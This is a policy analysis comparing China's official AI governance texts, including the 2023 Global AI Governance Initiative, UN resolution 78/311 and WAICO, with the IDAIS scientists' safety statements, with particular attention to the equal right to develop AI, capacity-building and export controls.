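# Development, capacity-building and opposition to containment in China's official AI texts, and their near-absence from scientists' safety statements

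## Which texts are being compared, and who writes them?

Since October 2023, the Chinese government has regularly issued documents on how the world should govern artificial intelligence. They include speeches by President Xi Jinping, a set of principles, several action plans, a UN General Assembly resolution that China sponsored and the founding agreement of a new organisation in Shanghai. Over roughly the same period, senior Chinese AI scientists have met foreign colleagues five times and signed a joint statement on AI safety at each meeting.

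Chinese officials repeatedly raise three themes: every country's equal right to develop AI, help for developing countries to build AI capacity, and opposition to export controls and technology blocs. The scientists' statements contain little on the first two and nothing on the third, though the signatories of the first statement did mention "capacity building" in its second sentence, according to the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The omissions are mostly on the scientists' side, since Chinese officials do write about safety. It was the second of the four points in Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

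### Four terms

**Capacity-building** is help with skills, computing power, data, infrastructure and institutions, so that a country can develop, use and govern AI itself. The milestones in the United Nations' *Objective 5.7* include training for 10,000 people, a study of ways to finance the work, and an online toolbox. Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the non-profit that organises the scientists' meetings, distinguishes capacity-building from the governance of the most advanced models. Speaking for himself in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), he pointed out that many regions can get open-source models but lack the infrastructure to run them.

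**Export controls** are government limits on selling or transferring chips, chipmaking tools, models or know-how abroad. Chinese officials mainly have American controls in mind. These cover advanced AI chips and, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A technology bloc is a group of states that share technology or rules with one another and restrict outsiders.

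**The Global South** means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself among them, and its diplomats write of "fellow developing countries". In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Johanna Costigan says this claim is increasingly strained as China's economic power grows.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Xi used the Chinese term, *shikong*, in his July 2026 speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known use of it specifically for AI. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders mean the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do.

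### Who speaks for China abroad

Xi proposed the first of the official texts and gave the keynote speech at the 2026 conference. Below him, most official statements come from the foreign ministry. Its head, Wang Yi, also sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Wang signed for China when 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

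The ministry's spokespeople handle the day-to-day exchanges. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the US company Anthropic, published an essay that cast AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. The spokesman Guo Jiakun responded with what Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, calls a sharp rebuke. In October Guo explained why every country has a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development, in Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). At the United Nations in New York, China's permanent mission negotiates drafts and speaks in debates. Visiting ministers sometimes speak there too. In May 2026 a vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, promoted China's capacity-building work there, according to China Daily's *China Calls for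 Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

Agencies that make domestic AI policy have recently issued such texts too. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, led the departments that released a plan for international cooperation in July 2026. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas, including data, computing power, talent and ethics. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, issued an initiative on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The industry ministry helped guide a third document, which Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes.

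### How much weight each kind of text carries

A speech by Xi is not legally binding, but it sets the line that ministries and companies then follow. Full texts of his speeches on AI are rare. Arcesati notes that his most substantive earlier remarks came in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. Xi can also use a speech to make new promises, as in July 2026, when he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years.

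An initiative is a list of principles that China invites others to accept. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) introduces its points with "we would like to suggest the following", and it contains no deadline, budget or means of enforcement. It has authority because officials have since built on it. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) calls it the "normative foundation" of the later texts, and in his speech Xi dated China's later efforts from it. The claim of an equal right to develop AI comes from this document.

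Plans get closer to commitments, though not always very close. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) has five goals and ten Chinese actions, and in nine of the ten, China or its government "is ready to" do something. Only one action, holding ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, has both a number and a date. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, which the Chinese Consulate in Düsseldorf carries in English, is a general appeal from the government for all parties to act.

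A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, so it does not bind states either, but it does show other governments' assent. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building, by consensus in July 2024, so Chinese diplomats can cite it as an agreed position of the membership. China announced the September 2024 plan at a meeting it held with Zambia during the Assembly's general debate, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presents the plan as a follow-up to the resolution.

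The WAICO agreement is a different sort of document because it sets up an intergovernmental organisation, with its seat in Shanghai, and the governments that signed it became members.

### How the scientists' statements come about

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes such talks in September 2026, at which American and Chinese officials agreed to keep discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. A Track II dialogue brings together people who do not formally represent their governments. They can discuss things that officials would rather avoid, and nothing they agree on commits a state. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on experience of such diplomacy to advise organisers of AI safety meetings.

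One of those three writers, Fynn Heide, helped develop the best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Heide and Conor McGurk later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began inside FAR.AI, another safety organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Its *Our mission* describes it as a US non-profit, and it takes no money from corporate AI labs. The series therefore has an American organiser, although half of its scientific founders are Chinese. Local partners vary, and the 2025 Shanghai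 meeting had two Chinese ones, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Participants draft the statements quickly. They spend the opening sessions discussing the risks and possible responses, then turn the discussion into a text and sign it. At Venice in 2024, the sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and the first half of the event went into the statement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) and *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) date the Venice and Beijing statements to the last day of each meeting. The 2026 London statement took three days to draft and sign, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders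 sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Each statement exists in English and Chinese; Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints both versions of the London one. Because these are consensus texts, a sentence that one participant cannot accept must be removed, or that participant will not sign.

After the discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. Ya-Qin Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference in making policy. However, Zhang is a founder of the series and did not name a policy.

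"Chinese scientists" is a loose description of the people who sign. The signatory lists of the first four IDAIS meetings include about 25 people who work in China. Most are senior figures, such as university deans, laboratory directors, ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. They are not a representative sample of China's AI researchers and have no mandate to speak for them. Some are not scientists, and some have ties to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two of the Shanghai signatories work at a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, according to China Daily (2025).

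### The texts by date

The two series began at almost the same time. The foreign ministry's copy of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* is dated 20 October 2023, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the first scientists' meeting to 18–20 October. Neither the initiative nor the scientists' first statement looks like a reply to the other. In July 2025, the scientists signed their Shanghai statement on the sidelines of the conference where the government released its action plan, according to aisafetychina's *World AI Conference Recap*.

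A few documents are hard to place in either group. In April 2026, 16 learned societies jointly called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). Scientists belong to these societies, but the societies issued the text as institutions, under a national association with close ties to the state. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists company staff and officials alongside academics. Both texts appear on the right below, with the IDAIS statements and a much larger appeal of 2025.

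| Date | Official texts | Scientists' statements |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative: principles for all states | IDAIS-Oxford: joint action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | | IDAIS-Beijing: red lines for AI development |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/311: capacity-building | |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan: five goals, ten Chinese actions | IDAIS-Venice: AI safety as a global public good |
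| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan; proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation | IDAIS-Shanghai: deception by AI systems, human control |
| September 2025 | AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative: applying AI across industries | Global Call for AI Red Lines: over 200 researchers and former leaders appeal to the UN |
| April 2026 | | IDAIS-London: AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; initiative of 16 Chinese societies: open and fair governance |
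| July 2026 | Xi's speech; WAICO agreement; plans on cooperation and development and on ethics; initiative on AI agents | *Singapore Consensus 2026*: AI safety, with participants from several sectors |
| October 2026 | Progress report on the 2024 capacity-building plan | |

### Three possible explanations

The two columns differ a lot, even though people in the same country, and sometimes in the same institutions, wrote or signed the texts in both. One possibility is that the scientists keep to the technical risks they know and leave development and trade to the diplomats. Another is that Chinese speakers stress development to the Global South and safety to Western researchers, whatever they themselves think. Or their priorities may really differ, with the state caring most about access to AI and the signatories about preventing catastrophe.

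## What do Chinese texts mean by an equal right to develop AI?

In Chinese official texts, the equal right to develop AI belongs to states and mainly means that no country should stop another from building or using the technology. Officials usually add, less firmly, that countries with the technology should help those without it. Both claims are in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative to all members. The government submitted it again in November 2025, as its *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN commission on science and technology.

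### The clause in the Initiative

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven unnumbered proposals. Most concern risk and ethics, such as testing systems by risk level, protecting personal data, avoiding discrimination and keeping AI under human control. The second is about sovereignty. The equal right appears in the fourth. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. The same proposal contains China's objection to exclusive groups and monopolies. The last proposal calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", as well as aid and a bigger say for developing countries.

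Size, strength and social system are all features of states. "Social system" is the usual diplomatic term for the difference between socialist and capitalist countries, so on this wording a government cannot lose the right because of how it rules. Individuals appear only in the Initiative's other proposals, as people whose privacy deserves protection or whom biased systems might harm. None of the eleven proposals gives a person a right to develop or use AI, and a citizen could not use the fourth against their own government. When ChinaTalk published Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, its editors added that the Initiative's support for open-source AI was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. A programmer in Shanghai who lost access to the site had no claim under the Initiative, because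 the right belonged to the state that had blocked it.

The Chinese and English versions of the Initiative differ slightly. In the Chinese text, countries "have" the right, while in the English they "should have" it. The Chinese verb for sharing knowledge and open-source technology is "encourage", which is weaker than the English "call for". The Chinese text also opposes only "malicious" obstruction of other countries' AI, while the English omits that word. The right is therefore a bit firmer in the Chinese, and the duties of others are a bit looser. A government that withheld a technology because it sincerely feared its use in a weapon could reply that it was not acting maliciously, though the Initiative does not specify who would judge its motives.

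### What other countries would owe

Lawyers and philosophers call a right negative if it only obliges others not to interfere, and positive if it obliges them to provide something. The Initiative does not use these terms, but it contains a claim of each kind.

Suppose a small country has no data centre. Its health ministry wants clinics to use a language model that works in the local language and runs on computers inside the country. It would need advanced chips, a model, reliable electricity and engineers.

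On the negative reading, the duties fall on governments that could obstruct the country's AI development. The United States, which controls exports of the best chips, should not refuse a sale to hold the country back or because it dislikes the regime, and its allies should not join in such a refusal. But no one has to help the country at their own expense, so the chipmaker can charge the market price and an AI company can keep its model private. If the ministry cannot afford the chips and so has no data centre, no one has violated the country's right.

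On the positive reading, the duties fall on those who have the technology. Developers would release models for anyone to download and adapt, and richer states would train the ministry's engineers and perhaps help pay for the computers. China itself would have substantial duties. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes China's models as approaching the frontier.

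The Initiative supports this second reading only in general terms. It says that "efforts should be made" to assist developing countries, but not who should make them or how much assistance they should give. It proposes sharing knowledge and open-source technology, which cost little to copy. The ministry's largest expenses would be chips and power, and the Initiative doesn't propose a way to pay for them.

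The proposal on sovereignty sets a more definite duty for whoever supplies the ministry. A company that provides AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The Chinese version, but not the English, adds that the company should accept that country's legal jurisdiction. If a Chinese company's model leaked patients' records, the ministry could cite China's own Initiative in asking the company to answer for the leak in the ministry's country. This duty is among the most concrete in the Initiative, and it binds Chinese exporters as much as American ones, though politically rather than legally.

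### Older ideas behind the right

The idea that development is a right is much older than China's AI policy. The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye first proposed it in 1972, and African states gave it legal recognition in their 1981 human rights charter, according to *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introduction written for the UN by Subedi, a law professor at Leeds. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration itself in 1986, with 146 votes in favour. The United States voted against it, and eight countries abstained, including Britain, Japan and West Germany. The Declaration is not legally binding, and Subedi adds that it does not clearly specify what anyone must do, a problem it shares with the positive half of China's claim.

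The AI clause and the Declaration differ, however, on who holds the right. In 1986 the Assembly gave it to "every human person and all peoples" and called the human person the central subject of development. Under the Declaration, states mostly have duties to create suitable conditions, cooperate and remove obstacles. They also have a right to make national development policies, but the Assembly made this a duty too, and tied it to people's participation and a fair distribution of the benefits. Subedi thinks one can read the Declaration as giving rights to states as well. He also writes that in the 1950s and 1960s UN members argued for a right of states to develop without outside interference, alongside their sovereignty over natural resources. The AI clause resembles those earlier arguments more than it resembles the Declaration.

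China's human rights doctrine connects the two. *The Right to Development* (2016), a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published for the Declaration's thirtieth anniversary, calls the rights to subsistence and development "the primary, basic human rights". It says the right to development belongs to each individual and also to "the country, the nation and the entire population", and that safeguarding it is a precondition for obtaining civil and political rights. A later white paper, as the State Council summarised it in 2021, puts subsistence ahead of every other right. The General Assembly's 1986 Declaration, by contrast, gives civil and political rights equal attention and says that promoting some human rights cannot justify denying others.

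In the 2016 paper, the government wanted all countries to enjoy "equality of rights, opportunities and rules" in international economic cooperation. The AI Initiative, issued seven years later, also borrows this wording and applies the same three nouns to AI. In August 2025, a commentary in China Daily presented the government's emphasis on AI capacity-building as adherence to the right to development.

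The preamble contains another inherited formula, in which China asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Huang points out that the official English version of the Initiative uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", so an English reader may miss that the formula covers accidents and uncontrolled systems as well as threats from other states. The formula rules out both ignoring risks for the sake of growth and treating risk as the only thing that counts, but it offers no guidance on how a government should choose when development and security conflict.

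### From shared benefits to "historical injustice"

The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) asked governments to ensure that all countries share the benefits of AI, and to let each country build an ethical system suited to its "national conditions". It already opposed malicious obstruction of other countries' technology. But it did not yet claim that countries have a right to AI, and the rights it mentioned were those of the public and of social groups.

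In July 2023, Zhang Jun set out five principles at the Security Council's meeting on AI, recorded in the *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, openness, and peaceful use. Under safety, he said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Under fairness, he was still talking about access, particularly for developing countries, and called their equal access to AI products and services crucial to closing the gap between North and South. He then complained about a "certain developed country" that obstructs others.

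Three months later, the Initiative described access as a right and gave it to all countries. China can therefore invoke the same sentence to complain about its own supply of chips that a poor country can invoke to ask for help. Huang thought at the time that Beijing was using one argument both to court developing countries and to resist American chip restrictions. He also found the argument powerful, and urged Western governments to offer poorer countries access to AI themselves.

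The wording then had mixed success abroad. In September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, affirmed that all countries enjoy the equal right to develop and use AI. They did so "in line with" the UN resolution of July 2024, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. But that resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), contains no such right. It states that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property.

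Xi has linked AI development to historical injustice. At the 2024 China–Africa summit, according to the text from China's Ministry of Commerce, he called modernisation "an inalienable right of all countries". He said that the Western approach to it had inflicted immense suffering on developing countries, which had since been trying to redress its "historical injustices". In his Shanghai keynote of July 2026, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, he asked countries to help the Global South with capacity-building, close the digital divide and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The new injustice would be for formerly colonised countries, which missed the industrial revolution or were harmed by it, to miss the AI revolution too. The German broadcaster DW also understood the phrase to be about fair access.

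That sentence offers help as the remedy, so it belongs to the positive side of the claim. Xi did not repeat the words "equal right" in the speech, and they do not appear in the foreign ministry's summary of the agreement that founded WAICO the day before, in which the stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But officials have not dropped the words. In October 2026 Guo Jiakun spoke of a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development. At least read literally, this goes further than the Initiative's right to develop AI, which a country could have without any means of exercising it. Basic capabilities require chips, power and trained people, so Guo's version again raises the question of who should provide them.

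### Repression at home

A government could use this right to defend surveillance or censorship. If each sovereign state decides its own AI policy, whatever its social system, foreigners have little standing to object when its police use AI to follow dissidents. The record gives some grounds for suspicion. Huang notes that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO text that called for an end to mass surveillance and would have banned China's own practices. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, analysed 794 speeches and other texts by Chinese diplomats at the UN from 2024 and 2025. AI appeared together with another of their themes 412 times, including 165 times with development and 54 with security. They conclude that the diplomats deliberately leave out surveillance, data governance and enforcement. This is their judgement from reading the speeches, and the counts alone cannot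 establish it because surveillance was not one of the categories they counted.

A defender of the Chinese position can fairly answer the charge that the right authorises repression by saying that a right against outside obstruction does not permit anything at home. States also have equal rights to trade and to sail the high seas, and nobody takes these as a licence to mistreat citizens. The Initiative also asks for privacy laws and opposes discrimination. This answer works less well when another government wants to act. If that government bans the sale of face-recognition software to a foreign police force, it is obstructing another country's use of AI, and the only exception it could invoke is the word "malicious" in the Chinese version. If individuals held the right, as in 1986, the people under surveillance would have a claim of their own.

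### China's own position

Johanna Costigan remarks that China's claim to be a developing country is increasingly strained. In a 2016 white paper, the government could still point out that China ranked 90th of 188 countries on the UN's human development index, although it acknowledged that this already put China in the "high" group. China now builds some of the world's best AI models, which makes it an odd representative for countries that have no data centre.

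Whether China is still poor hardly matters to the negative claim, because the Initiative gives the right to strong and weak states alike. The positive claim does depend on who is poor, but there China now presents itself as a donor, as in Xi's offer of training places. Showing that China is no longer poor would therefore refute neither claim. But its wealth does give it different interests from the health ministry in the example. China has money, engineers and electricity, and mostly wants others to stop restricting sales, whereas the ministry needs someone to pay. If the United States lifted all its controls, China would gain a great deal, but the ministry might gain nothing.

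### Dangerous systems

The right may also conflict with limits on the most dangerous AI. If all states may develop AI, it is hard to justify forbidding one of them to build a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, or one that its makers cannot control. Open-source release makes such limits harder to enforce, since no one can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that the risks of releasing open models grow as the models become more powerful. Arcesati mentioned press reports that China might restrict foreign access to its own models, though she could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing know-how.

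An "equal" right to develop AI can still be a limited one. A ban that applies to every state alike leaves their rights equal, and the Initiative's call for "equal rules" fits that reading. The Initiative also calls for risk-based testing, human control and joint action against terrorist misuse. China has accepted limits of this kind in other fields. The Chinese government's *Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) supports "the equal right of all countries to use outer space peacefully", and in the same list it backs the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls against the spread of weapons.

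The AI clause omits the word "peacefully", though, and the nuclear treaty treats states unequally. It lets five states, including China, keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. A limit on advanced AI could easily work the same way. If governments agreed to stop at today's most capable systems, the United States and China would keep what they have and everyone else would have to stay behind them. Although the limit would be for safety, many developing countries would also see it as the new historical injustice that Xi warned about.

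## What did the 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building say and change?

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024. The resolution includes much of China's case for helping poorer countries, but not its claim of an equal right to develop AI. It recommends training, finance and the sharing of technology, but it provided no money and set up no new body. China soon set up a forum in New York centred on the resolution.

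### How China gathered 143 sponsors

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, presented the draft for a core group of 19 countries. The group included Brazil, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Zambia, Russia, Iran and Cuba, but no Western country. China held four rounds of consultations with UN members and also met some of them separately, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *97th plenary meeting* (2024). Fu told the meeting that China had taken on board their "reasonable" suggestions, but did not say which ones it had turned down.

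On 25 June, 28 countries formally tabled the text, again none of them Western. Others could sign up until adoption, and Fu invited them to. By adoption, the UN General Assembly's list had grown to 143 sponsors, about three-quarters of the membership, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) describes the United States as a last-minute addition, and Fu thanked it for its "positive role". India was the most prominent country that did not sponsor the text.

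The Assembly adopted the draft of 25 June essentially word for word. If China made concessions to bring the United States in, it probably made them before that date.

### What the Assembly asked of governments and the UN

The resolution has a preamble giving reasons and 15 numbered paragraphs containing the requests. The UN General Assembly "calls upon" governments to do fairly vague things, such as fostering an enabling environment for cooperation, but mostly uses the weaker "encourages" for things that cost money.

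The resolution encourages states to include AI capacity-building in their national development plans and invest in it, and encourages others to increase finance and technical assistance for developing countries. A later paragraph lists forms this help could take: policy exchanges, training, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". That last phrase, common in UN texts, means that the owner of a technology has to consent to the transfer and can charge for it. The health ministry in the earlier example could therefore cite the resolution when asking for training, but not to claim chips or a model that a company wants to keep private. The text mentions infrastructure, connectivity and skills, but never computing power.

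The Assembly addresses these requests to developed countries "and those developing countries in a position to do so". The second group is small, and China is the obvious member. The wording lets China provide aid while keeping its status as a developing country.

Other paragraphs of the resolution say states should pay attention to minority languages in training data, act against algorithmic bias, and remove barriers facing women, disabled people, Indigenous peoples and people in rural areas. The Assembly is more cautious about open-source AI than China's own Initiative, and asks governments to consider both the benefits and the risks before they expand the use of open-source AI.

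The Assembly asks UN agencies to do research, report on progress and give countries tailored help, all within their existing mandates and resources. It also supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation. This role mattered to China, which objects to American-led groups outside the UN. Fu called the UN the most representative and inclusive international forum, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

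The resolution's last paragraph contains its only request with a deadline. It asks the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the particular challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity. He was to do so "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the Assembly gave him no extra budget.

### How it differs from the American resolution

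The Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, led by the United States, three months earlier, on 21 March 2024. China was not among the countries that supported the American draft a week before its adoption, in a joint statement that the EU's diplomatic service published as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). But it joined the sponsors at the last minute, according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The United States was also late in backing China's resolution.

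More than 100 countries sponsored both the Chinese-led and the American-led resolutions, so most governments evidently did not feel they were choosing a side. Russia, Iran and Cuba sponsored only the Chinese-led one, and India, Argentina and the Philippines only the American-led one.

The two texts share a good deal of language. In both, the Assembly resolves to bridge the AI and other digital divides "between and within countries", asks for systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy", and supports the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms. The American-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also addresses capacity-building. It has a long paragraph on help for developing countries and, unlike the Chinese-led text, mentions access to computing power. Fu described the two as complementary,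 with the American text "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity.

The main differences are in how much each contains on safety and rights:

| Subject | American-led resolution, March 2024 | Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Testing before release, reporting of incidents, risk monitoring, labels for AI-generated content | A general wish for safe systems, and measures against bias |
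| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States should respect human rights; no call to stop using any system |
| Privacy | Several references, including protection of personal data | No reference |
| Help for developing countries | One long paragraph and scattered references | Most of the text |
| Standing of states | All countries should be able to take part | States "should enjoy equal opportunities" |
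| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

Privacy is the most telling of these. The American-led text defines safe, secure and trustworthy systems with a list of qualities. The Chinese-led text repeats the first part of that list (human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights) but leaves out the next item, "privacy preserving". A resolution about training and infrastructure has less reason to deal with privacy, and the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter list. Still, the omission fits Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's observation that Chinese diplomats at the UN avoid surveillance and data governance, although neither resolution mentions surveillance by name.

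The July resolution acknowledges that badly designed or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", but says little more about safety. Carlos Correa directs the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. His paper *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024) overstates the resolution's safety content, saying that it calls for robust frameworks to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks. The resolution contains no such call.

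The American-led resolution is much more detailed, but its safeguards, such as watermarks, data protection and notices to users, are mostly for ordinary products. Neither text mentions loss of control. When the American ambassador introduced the March resolution, she said that people must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, but the resolution itself contains nothing so dramatic. Texts that nearly every government can accept seem to omit extreme risks, whichever country drafts them, which matters when comparing them with the statements of a few dozen scientists who met specifically to discuss those risks.

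Both resolutions exclude military AI. In the preamble to the Chinese-led one, the Assembly notes that the text "does not touch" military development or use. Fu told reporters that the military side was also very important and that China broadly supported other countries' plans for a separate resolution on it.

### The clause on the business environment

In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. A shorter, better-known version, "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", comes from Fu's summary of the resolution, which China Daily quoted.

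Read literally, the clause is about how governments treat companies. For instance, they should not write rules that favour domestic firms over foreign ones. But it can also serve as a mild objection to export controls. If the United States lets a company in one country buy an AI product but bars a company in China from buying it, the Chinese company can call that discrimination. There is some support for this reading in the text, since paragraph 6 applies across the whole "life cycle" of AI systems and the preamble lists sale and procurement among its stages.

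Fu used the clause in this way on the day of adoption. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu called these measures sanctions, said they did not align with the principle of an inclusive business environment, and urged the United States to lift them. His argument would also cover the American controls on chip exports, which dated from October 2022.

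An American official could answer that the clause applies only to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems in civilian use, and that it therefore does not cover a control meant to keep chips out of weapons programmes. The official could also argue that a chip is not an AI system. The resolution does not settle the matter, since it does not mention chips, exports, sanctions or any particular country.

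The United States had also already accepted the words. The same phrase appears in paragraph 9 of the March resolution, only there it has a different setting. It comes after an appeal to companies to obey the law, in a passage about cooperation between the public and private sectors, competitive markets and opportunities for small businesses. The Chinese-led drafters took the phrase out of that passage, gave it a paragraph of its own and addressed it to "the international community", which includes governments. American diplomats could hardly object to language that they had sponsored in March. (The phrase may not have been American in origin, as they had consulted over 120 countries on their text.)

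A sentence in the preamble is arguably more pointed. The Assembly notes "with concern" that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. The March resolution has no equivalent. Its references to breaches of international law concern AI systems that people design or use unlawfully, whereas this sentence could also cover one state's actions against another's AI industry. China can say that American sanctions are such actions, while the United States, which considers its controls lawful, can agree with the sentence and deny that it applies to them.

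Correa, who is outside both governments, considers the business-environment clause a crucial element of the resolution. He connects it with the passage on open-source software and open models rather than with chips, because these can help developing countries build their own AI. A small country with no prospect of buying the most advanced chips has good reason to read the clause this way.

### How much the consensus proves

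The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024, which means the chair asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt it and no one objected. No country is recorded as explaining its position before or after the adoption.

News reports often read too much into adoption without a vote. Xinhua's article on the Chinese-led text, *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), describes "over 140 countries saying yes", although no country voted. SecurityWeek's *UN Adopts Resolution Backing Efforts to Ensure Artificial Intelligence is Safe* treats the adoption of the American-led text as proof that all 193 members supported it. A government that stays silent shows only that it did not think the text worth blocking. Sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a government has to put its name to the draft. The 143 sponsors therefore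 do show wide support for the idea that poorer countries need help with AI.

The resolution is only a recommendation, so its adoption does not show that anyone will pay for capacity-building. Bloomberg News called it "largely symbolic". The United States sponsored it without lifting its chip controls or withdrawing the new investment rule, which suggests that American officials did not expect it to constrain them.

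The 143 countries that sponsored the resolution also did not endorse the whole of China's programme, only the parts that demanded least of them. The resolution shares the Global AI Governance Initiative's concern for developing countries and for the UN's role, and Xinhua said it "fully embodies the core principles" of the Initiative. But it replaces the Initiative's equal right to develop AI with "equal opportunities" and omits the objections to exclusive groups and technological monopolies.

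### What followed at the UN

At the September 2024 meeting where China announced its capacity-building plan, Wang Yi proposed that China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends. He also rejected using "a single set of values" as the only standard for governing AI, according to Lingua Sinica, a site that tracks China's media and outreach abroad.

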